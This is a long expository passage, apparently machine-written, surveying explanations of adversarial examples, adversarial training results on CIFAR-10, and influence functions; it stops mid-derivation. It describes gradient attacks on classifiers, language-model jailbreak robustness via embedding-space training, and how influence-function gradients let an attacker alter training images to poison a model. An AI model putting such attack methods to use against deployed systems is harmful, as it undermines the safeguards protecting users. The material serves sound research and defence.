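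The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that copying features was their hypothesis. If the first network's adversarial examples reversed only accidental quirks, copying those quirks would be useless on new images. A third experiment, in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), makes this reply convincing.

Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network but no others. Each step of the attack combined a gradient that pushed the target network towards the wrong label with one that kept ten other networks on the right label. Under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule relabelling with the new perturbations,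 the resulting network got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for PGD. It had mostly learned the visible shapes and applied the shifted labels to them.

Nakkiran's images match the first network's answers as well as the PGD images do, but a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify. So leaked answers alone can't explain the original result. The experiment also shows that networks have many adversarial examples that don't depend on useful features. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs or that the dataset is their only cause. They claim that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because ordinary attacks find useful features.

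A later objection concerns what "useful" means. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust datasets using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure. They trained networks on them without labels, using tasks like filling in hidden patches of an image or removing noise. To see what each network had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, learning with labels from the non-robust images achieved 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with natural images. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly, achieved only 7.4%, and learning to remove noise achieved 14.1%. For the robust images, the corresponding figures were 88.0%,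 77.5% and 86.1%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training task and carry little information about the images in general. This limits the theory, but classifiers are still vulnerable, because a non-robust feature only has to be a shortcut to the label. The non-robust images also came from a network trained to classify, which favours features that suit classification. Li and colleagues also question the robust dataset, because networks trained on it have little robustness under AutoAttack in the maximum norm. Ilyas and colleagues had used Euclidean attacks, so this test changed both the norm and the attack, and the two results don't directly contradict each other.

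### More features than dimensions

In work on the superposition hypothesis, a feature is something that the network represents, such as "has fur", and it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 directions at right angles to each other. If few features are present in any one input, the network can store many more than 20 by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, but this is normally harmless because few features are active together.

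An attacker can make these small errors add up, as many small pixel changes do, by slightly raising every feature that overlaps with one that matters for the decision. The size of the effect depends on how the network has arranged its features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when its inputs are sparser. When Gorton and Lewis varied sparsity, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks aimed at single output features. A different gradient attack showed the same trend, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these small models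 changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other.

The evidence from real networks is much weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change or measure superposition in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary and should do so less accurately when more features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones. In the last group of layers, images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images did (351 against 126), while FGSM hardly changed the number. Both results fit the hypothesis, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some other change might also make its activations easier to rebuild.

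Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more exact prediction that the overlaps determine which perturbation works best in a small linear network. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give 0. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept all the classes apart, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. An attack counted only if the true label, which the researchers could recompute exactly, stayed the same.

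The training data matter because they affect how a network arranges its features. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also shifts the scores of other classes, and overlap between classes in the final layer should predict those shifts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier,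 with a clean accuracy of 58.7%. Overlap in the final layer therefore predicts little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for all its classes, unless something else makes the network use fewer of them. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, did this and raised the correlation to 0.79. The paper describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

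Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network with 100 features, multiplying 30 of them by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces overlap because it discards non-robust features, leaving the network fewer features to store.

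However, the design makes that outcome very likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average size of an input, or about 1.3 when a fifth of the features are active. Weak features never exceed 0.2, so the attacker can overwhelm any of them. Ignoring a weak feature also adds very little to the network's loss, because the loss uses squared errors and a weak feature contributes about 900 times less to it than a strong one. The networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, so the experiment can't test whether a network would ignore a feature that helps classification.

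### Wrong labels

Large networks can fit every label in their training set, including wrong ones, and still do well on clean test images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows that fitting wrong labels can nevertheless make a network vulnerable to attack. Suppose that the data form tight clusters, each containing inputs of a single class, and that a few training labels are wrong at random. With enough training examples, every cluster will contain at least one mislabelled example. A classifier that fits all the training labels gives the wrong answer at that point, and every other input in the cluster is at most one cluster diameter away from it. An attacker who can move inputs that far can therefore move any input in the cluster to the mislabelled point.

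Their theorem implies that, with 100 equally common clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 92,000 training examples are enough for the argument to cover every cluster with 99% probability. The classifier's clean accuracy could still be essentially perfect, because it might be wrong only at the mislabelled points. The result holds for any classifier that fits the training labels perfectly, whether or not it is a neural network.

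Sanyal and colleagues tested this by taking one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, making 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipping some of the labels. When the pixel noise was slight, the network couldn't fit the wrong labels and stayed robust. When the pixel noise was strong, it fitted all of them, and over a range of flip rates its test error stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. Most adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, as the theorem suggests. On the full MNIST dataset, wrong labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error.

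Nakkiran built a dataset of all-black and all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Yet a ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of the training labels misclassified almost all test images after changes of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. By any reasonable definition these images contain no non-robust features, so fitting the wrong labels must have made the network fragile.

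MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain wrong labels, but Sanyal and colleagues say that removing them isn't enough to make a network robust, because ordinary training also tends to find boundaries that are simpler than robustness requires. More detailed labels help with this, so even correct labels can leave a network more vulnerable if they are too coarse. CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 narrow classes grouped into broader ones. The researchers trained one network on the narrow classes and added up its scores within each group, then compared it with a network trained directly on the broad classes. The network trained on narrow classes had a lower error under attack at every perturbation budget.

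The later paper *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the assumption of neat clusters and proves a link between fitted label noise and vulnerability for any data distribution. It finds that spreading wrong labels at random is nearly as harmful as placing the same number in the worst positions. The wrong labels in real datasets are usually less harmful than random ones, so experiments with randomly flipped labels may overstate the harm from real label noise.

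### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Fitting wrong labels forces a network's output to change abruptly between neighbouring points. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculate how abrupt it must be. They measure this by the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. For n noisy training examples with d input values each, and a network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about

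√(n · d / p)

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit needs about n · d, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit needs about 154 million parameters. For a network with p parameters, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant scales as √(n · d / p). ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so by this formula its smallest possible Lipschitz constant is about 3.7 times that of a network with 154 million.

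The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the relevant dimension d is probably much smaller. The law also gives only the minimum number of parameters needed for a smooth fit. Having more parameters doesn't guarantee that training will produce one, and large networks given only ordinary training are still easy to fool.

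### The distribution of pixel values

Inputs can make robustness harder or easier to achieve, even when their labels are right. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding and colleagues (2019) altered whole datasets while keeping each picture recognisable. They smoothed MNIST digits, which blurs their sharp edges into greys, and saturated CIFAR-10 photographs, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1, then trained and tested networks on the altered images. Clean accuracy after ordinary training stayed much the same, but robust accuracy after adversarial training changed a great deal, falling as the digits became smoother and rising as the photographs became more saturated.

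A simple case suggests why. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and an attacker can move it by at most 0.1, a classifier can recover the original by rounding. If pixels can take any value in between, a reading of 0.55 could have started anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, and rounding no longer helps. One and the same ε is therefore a harder test on some datasets than on others, and a robust accuracy on MNIST tells us little about what to expect on photographs. (Robust learning also seems to need more training data than ordinary learning, which is a separate difficulty.)

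Some theorists argue that in certain high-dimensional distributions, most inputs lie close to any possible decision boundary, so no classifier could be robust. Ilyas and colleagues answer that this can't fully explain adversarial examples on standard datasets, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on them.

### Where the explanations agree and where they conflict

Non-robust features and label noise can affect the same network, but they call for different remedies. Correcting the labels, or stopping training before the network fits the wrong ones, should remove the vulnerability from noise, but not the vulnerability from non-robust features, which help predict the label even when every label is correct. The relabelling experiment can also distinguish useful features from accidents of training, because a new network can learn to classify ordinary images from perturbations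 that reverse useful features, but not from Nakkiran's perturbations. The pixel distribution can contribute alongside either cause, because it affects how far a given budget can move any pattern.

Accounts of superposition differ in how they relate to the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi's adds to it by describing what happens inside a network when it keeps or drops non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis likewise add to it, suggesting that the relabelled images teach a new network because adversarial perturbations contain overlapping traces of useful features. But Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues consider a feature non-robust if a small change to the input can reverse it, a problem that a larger network would also face. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust in a network that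 stores it separately from the others and fragile in one that doesn't.

These views predict different results if a network gets enough capacity to store its features separately while the training images stay the same. The small linear network lost all its adversarial examples under those conditions. But using anything except the evidence that defines the true label would not have improved its performance on the task, so the theory of non-robust features would predict the same outcome. An experiment could distinguish the two views by reducing superposition throughout a network trained on ordinary photographs, but Gorton and Lewis knew of no method for doing that.

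## How adversarial training works and how much it achieves

Adversarial training doesn't require knowing why a network is fragile, because any weakness the attack finds adds to the training loss. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training.

### The objective and one training step

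Mądry and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss on each training example with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over every allowed δ, of L((x + δ, y), θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half. If the worst-case loss on an image is below that figure, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. Nobody can compute the inner maximum of a deep network exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

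1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with the parameters held still: start at a random point within 8/255 of the original and take seven PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient, and throw the altered images away.

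The network has changed by the time the same picture comes up again, so the attack starts over. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so this update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Why the update can ignore how the attack would change

Step 3 treats the altered images as constants, even though the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. The gradient might therefore seem to need a correction for this dependence.

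Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, says that it doesn't if a single perturbation is worse than all the others. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss, φ(θ) for its maximum over δ, and δ* for the perturbation that reaches the maximum. Then

gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of g(θ, δ*) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

A small change in θ moves δ* slightly, but the loss is flat around its maximum, so this movement barely changes the loss. If δ* lies at the edge of the budget, it can only slide along the edge, where the same argument applies. In a weighted sum, for example, the worst change depends only on the signs of the weights, so it stays exactly the same until a sign flips.

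The theorem's guarantee is weaker when several perturbations tie for worst. Suppose θ has two entries and two perturbations tie, with parameter gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Subtracting a small multiple η of the first gradient from θ lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5η but raises it at the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss goes up. A small step in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

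A step against the gradient at a worst-case perturbation does not always lower the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues claimed that it does. Their proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the loss, but when several perturbations are equally bad, the opposite step need not lower it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the usual step can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate, and proposes an alternative method. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which discusses this method for text classifiers, explains that the best direction depends on all the tied perturbations, so the method has to approximate it from a limited number of them. Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still performs better on networks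 with standard components, and that current theory can't explain why.

PGD also finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where that local maximum is the worst point. The update therefore makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, but not necessarily against one who can search beyond it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can make the parameter update misleading, and adds that people usually stop the attack early anyway.

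*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) offers a partial guarantee. It uses the input gradient to estimate how much more the loss could rise if the altered image moved elsewhere within the budget, and it proves a convergence result for the whole procedure when this estimate is small enough and the loss is smooth enough. The best reason to trust the approximation is still empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training.

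### What adversarial training penalises

For a linear classifier one can solve the inner maximum by hand. Let the score be w·x and the label y be +1 or −1, so that y·w·x, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. The earlier argument about weighted sums gives the worst case, in which every input value moves by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin:

smallest possible margin = y·w·x − ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

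The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst loss occurs at the smallest margin, and adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−(y·w·x − ε‖w‖₁)))

The attack reduces the margin by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Under a Euclidean budget, the Euclidean norm replaces the L1 norm, as Sabelli (2026) derives in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*.

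Statisticians often add an L1 penalty to a loss, but here the norm sits inside the loss, which changes how it acts. If s is the probability of the wrong label after the attack, the gradient for weight i is

−s · (y·xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ))

An example that the classifier gets right by a wide margin even under attack has an s near zero, so it barely penalises the weights. Across the other examples, a positive weight grows only if its input value agrees with the label by more than ε on average, with harder examples counting more.

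In the two-value example from the discussion of non-robust features, the best ordinary classifier relies mainly on the second value, which averages only +0.1 or −0.1. Its accuracy falls from 98.7% on clean inputs to 7.6% under attack at ε = 0.2. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 sets the second weight to exactly zero, because the attacker can shift the value by more than its average. Clean accuracy falls to 84.1%, and accuracy under attack rises to 78.8%. At ε = 0.05 the second value would keep a positive weight, because the attacker could not reverse its average.

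Sabelli analyses a related case, least-squares regression with normally distributed data and perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Up to constant factors, adversarial training in this case behaves like ordinary training with a penalty on the squared weights, except that the penalty's strength changes during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of an ordinary penalised regression.

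For a small enough perturbation budget ε, a deep network's worst-case loss is roughly its clean loss plus ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Adversarial training therefore directly penalises sensitivity to the input, though this formula holds only where the loss is close to linear in the input.

Mądry and colleagues also examined the first layer of their robust MNIST network. It had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters pass on a pixel's brightness above some threshold and output zero below it, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect on the rest of the network. This suits digits, whose pixels are nearly all ink or blank. When they tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled that network on every test image.

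### One-step training and its collapse

If the loss were linear within the budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would find the worst perturbation in one step, and training would take two passes per update instead of eight. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images and 95.1% of images altered by FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%.

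Accuracy that rises under attack is a warning sign that the network may be identifying the label from the perturbation. This can happen with FGSM because it uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and produces only one altered image for each gradient. Mądry and colleagues say the network overfits to this restricted set of examples.

A network can lower its loss on FGSM images by becoming less sensitive to all perturbations within the budget, or by curving its loss surface so that following the gradient at the clean image leads to a perturbation that doesn't fool it. In the second case, adversarial examples still exist, but a single step no longer finds them. This is the obstructed-gradient problem again, but here it results from training rather than deliberate design.

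The failure is often sudden. Accuracy under PGD rises for a while, then drops to almost nothing over a short stretch of training while accuracy under FGSM jumps. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and a developer who tests only with FGSM will mistake the jump for progress. (Robust overfitting is a slower decline that also affects training with PGD.) Taking more attack steps usually prevents the collapse, and adding them only when the gradient starts to change direction along the attack saves some computation. With a small enough ε, the problem largely goes away because FGSM and PGD find nearly the same examples.

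### TRADES and the cost in clean accuracy

Training with PGD lowered the clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, and that of a network a tenth as wide from 92.7% to 79.4%. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that the smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, rather than just the image itself, and this can take a much more complicated boundary.

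TRADES, a method from 2019, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It rests on the fact that a network can fail under attack for two reasons: it was wrong about the clean image, or the attack changed its answer. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, call the rate of changed answers susceptibility, and write

robust error ≤ clean error + susceptibility

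TRADES has one term for each part:

loss on the clean image + β · [ the maximum, over every allowed δ, of the difference between the predictions on x and on x + δ ]

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When β is zero, this is ordinary training. A large β favours predictions that stay constant around each image, even when those predictions are wrong.

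The second term never uses the label, so images without labels can contribute to it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRADES as a consistency penalty that balances the two accuracies, and contrasts it with MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples. The paper's method builds on losses of this kind, and adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.56% to 57.55%.

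In the two-value example, all of the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable, because the attacker can reverse the best clue to the label. For photographs, it is less clear how much of the loss is unavoidable. Clarysse and colleagues cite earlier theory in which a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but fitting adversarial examples raises clean error only because the training set is small. More data would then reduce the loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that changing the attack strength for training images near the decision boundary makes very little difference to robustness. If so, attacking those images at full strength may lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

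### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The first row comes from Mądry and colleagues, who tested with 20 steps of PGD. The other rows come from Huang and colleagues, who compared their own results with published ones under AutoAttack. "Alignment" is their own addition. Parameter counts are approximate.

| Training method | Network and parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
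|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | Wide ResNet, 46 million | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, recent baseline | Wide ResNet-34-10, 46 million | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| The same with alignment | Wide ResNet-34-10, 46 million | none | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| With generated images | Wide ResNet-28-10, 36 million | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| With generated images | Wide ResNet-28-10, 36 million | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
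| With generated images | Wide ResNet-70-16, 267 million | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With generated images | Vision transformer B/2, 86 million | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| The same with alignment | Vision transformer B/2, 86 million | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The comparison leaves out the models that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, so it doesn't settle which model holds the record.

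Without extra images, robust accuracy rose by about ten points in nine years, though the true gain is probably a little larger because AutoAttack is the harder test. Extra images, together with larger networks and longer training, added about 15 more. Clean accuracy also rose, and the best model in the table is about as accurate on clean images as the ordinary network of 2017. An ordinary network trained on the same 50 million images might be more accurate still, so adversarial training may still reduce clean accuracy.

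The extra images come from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. The gain is surprising because the diffusion model learns only from CIFAR-10, so no new photographs are added. Training length explains little of the gain from one million images to 20 million. With one million, doubling the number of passes raised robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.96%.

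Researchers have mostly attributed the benefit of generated images to their quality. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor, and point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also counted how many directions in its last internal layer a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11, which they interpret as a sign of simpler representations that generalise better.

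Their alignment method also uses the diffusion model, by rewarding the classifier during adversarial training when its internal representation of an attacked image resembles the diffusion model's representation of the original. As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With one million generated images, robust accuracy dropped from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than with no alignment. Learning to generate images therefore seems to help in a way that training on noisy images alone does not.

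Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. The best figures that Huang and colleagues report are 37.43% on CIFAR-100 at the same perturbation budget and 56.42% on ImageNet at 4/255.

### How far more data can take it

Bartoldson and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on large sets of generated images to estimate how high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could go. They found that robustness grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, as Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Part of the reason is that some of the attacked images also fool people. A change of 8/255 is supposed to leave the true label intact, but in those images it evidently doesn't. It makes little sense to count a network wrong on them, so the realistic target at this budget is nearer 90% than 100%. The best model in the table is 18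 points below 90%.

Better generated images also make the training more efficient, according to the same summary, while poor ones limit what scale can achieve.

Zimmerli and colleagues' own experiments ask what data alone can do. They tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. These models had mostly had no adversarial training. The attacks were visible changes with no ε, such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic renderings, and they made no use of gradients. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Averaged over the attacks, it followed

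attack success rate (%) = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, increasing the training data from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the rate only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in data lowers it by 3.2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 13.4. Models with more data also tend to be larger, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or size alone. The choice of data mattered too. DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from a curated collection, had the lowest rate at 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it.

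These results provide little evidence about small worst-case changes, but they suggest that ordinary training on more pictures is a slow way to get robustness of any kind.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can leave a network *less* robust than ordinary training when there are few training examples and the attack reduces the information an image holds about the object itself. Clarysse and colleagues call these directed attacks. They include covering part of an object with a small black square, or changing the lighting on only the bird in a photograph. People can still recognise the object after such changes.

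They prove the effect for a linear classifier. Each input has one informative value, which is +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, and many values of pure noise. There are fewer training examples than noise values, and the attacker can change only the informative value, by less than r/2. A classifier that used only the informative value would never be wrong, with or without an attack. But training under attack makes that value look weaker, since its size shrinks from r/2 to r/2 minus the training budget. In a small training set the noise values can also separate the two classes by pure chance, so the classifier puts more of its weight on them. The robust error is

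Φ(−(r/2 − training ε) / φ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and φ is larger when there are more noise values per training example. The error rises with every increase in the training budget. Take r = 12, 1,000 input values, 50 training examples, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a test budget of 4.5. The formula then gives a robust error of roughly 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training at the same budget of 4.5.

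Adversarial training also increased robust error on photographs when there were few training images. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds and attacked them by changing the lighting on the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the network slightly less susceptible to the attack but raised clean error by more than that, so robust error rose. Adversarial training increased robust error with fewer than about 200 images and reduced it with more. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attack was a black square of two by two pixels, adversarial training also did harm until the training set was large enough.

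In these small-data cases, a weaker training attack gave better results, the opposite of the lesson from one-step training. Stopping training early didn't remove the harm. These results are consistent with the gains on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, where there are many examples and the perturbations hide very little, but they are a problem for someone who has a few dozen pictures and wants protection against stickers or shadows.

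### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training doesn't ensure robustness to changes that the training attack couldn't make. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, was at least as accurate against smaller perturbations, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. A network that depends on brightness thresholds has little protection once a perturbation is large enough to push blank pixels past them.

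Robustness under one norm carries over only partly to others. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that adversarial training seems to work well in practice "at least" against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted changes that were large in Euclidean distance. But they measured this with PGD, which relies on gradients, and the network's thresholding filters have zero gradient below their thresholds, so the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

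Huang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against changes measured in the maximum norm, then tested them with Euclidean changes of up to 0.5. Robust accuracy ranged from about 62% to 74%, so much of the protection carried over. But tuning a method for one norm can reduce robustness in the other. One published change to the architecture of the largest Wide ResNet raised its robust accuracy in the maximum norm from 70.69% to 71.07% and lowered it in the Euclidean norm from 69.78% to 68.71%.

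The limits of this training are easier to see when the changes to the images are visible. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on a set of images, half of them overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The networks learned to cope with masks of new shapes, but not with masks in new colours. Six people who classified masked images from ten easy classes stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of opacity tested, whatever the masks covered.

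### Adversarial training for language models

PGD can't make a small change to a word, but it can make one to an embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word). In embedding-space adversarial training, the developer perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The developer also trains the model on ordinary requests so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. This is the min-max objective with embeddings in place of pixels, and it takes far less computation than searching through possible wordings at every update. But most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, and a real attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, which can change the embeddings far more than the perturbation budget allows. So even if a model resists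 perturbed embeddings, developers still have to test it against attacks in actual text.

The evidence on scale is less encouraging for language models than for image models. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of the research, larger language models are not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, extra computing power currently helps the attacker more than the defender. Larger models gain more from defensive training, which might eventually shift the balance, but that is an extrapolation.

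## How influence functions estimate the effect of a change in the training data

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to its input x, but the network's predictions also depend on the training set S. Influence functions estimate this dependence without retraining the network, by treating the learned solution as a smooth function of the data and calculating how quickly the solution changes as the data changes.

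### From extra weight on one example to new parameters

Let R(θ) be the average training loss, and let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the parameters, computed at the learned solution. Now give z a small extra weight w, so that training minimises

R(θ) + w · L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. When w rises slightly from zero, two things happen to the gradient. It changes by g(z) per unit of w, because the loss on z now counts for more. It also changes because θ moves, at a rate set by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how R curves around the learned solution. The gradient has to stay at zero, so the two changes cancel:

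H · (dθ/dw) + g(z) = 0

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ g(z)

This rate is the influence of z on the parameters. Every example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting w to −1/n, and the parameters move by about (1/n) · H⁻¹ g(z). Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives

change in test loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) · g(test) · H⁻¹ g(z)

If the result is positive, training without z would raise the test loss. The estimate is for one training example and one test example, whereas uniform stability bounds how much replacing any training example could change the loss on any example.

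### Why the other examples matter

The Hessian H is the average curvature of the training losses. In a direction where those losses curve steeply, even a small change in the parameters makes the model fit the other examples worse, which limits how far the parameters move. In a flat direction, the other examples limit the movement very little. Koh and Liang therefore describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

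Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01, and a training example has a gradient of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Dividing each gradient entry by its curvature gives 0.1 and 1. The example moves the second parameter ten times as far as the first, even though its gradient there is a hundred times smaller.

In logistic regression the parameter gradient is −s · y · x, where s is the probability on the wrong label. The influence of z on a test loss is then proportional to

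s(test) · s · (x(test) · H⁻¹ x)

with a sign that depends on whether the labels agree. An example that the model fits badly has a large s and so more influence. Koh and Liang checked what the Hessian adds by training such a model to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹ every training 7 appears to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 appears to hurt. With H⁻¹ in place, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful. Looking for training images that resemble the test image would have missed them.

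### Altering a training input

Someone can also leave z in the training set and change its input from x to x + δ. This is the same as taking a weight of 1/n away from the old example and giving it to the new one, so the parameters change by about

−(1/n) · H⁻¹ [g(altered z) − g(z)]

Koh and Liang point out that δ need not be small for this formula to make sense, since the weight moves smoothly from one example to the other even if the edit swaps a word or flips a label. For a small δ and continuous inputs, the difference between the two gradients is close to M · δ. Here M is the mixed derivative, the rate at which the example's parameter gradient changes as its input changes. It has a row for each parameter and a column for each input value. Putting it into the formula gives

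change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) · g(test) · H⁻¹ M δ

The factors in front of δ multiply out to a list of numbers, one for each pixel of the *training* image. An attacker can follow these numbers in the same way as the input gradient in the fast gradient sign method.

For logistic regression one can write M out:

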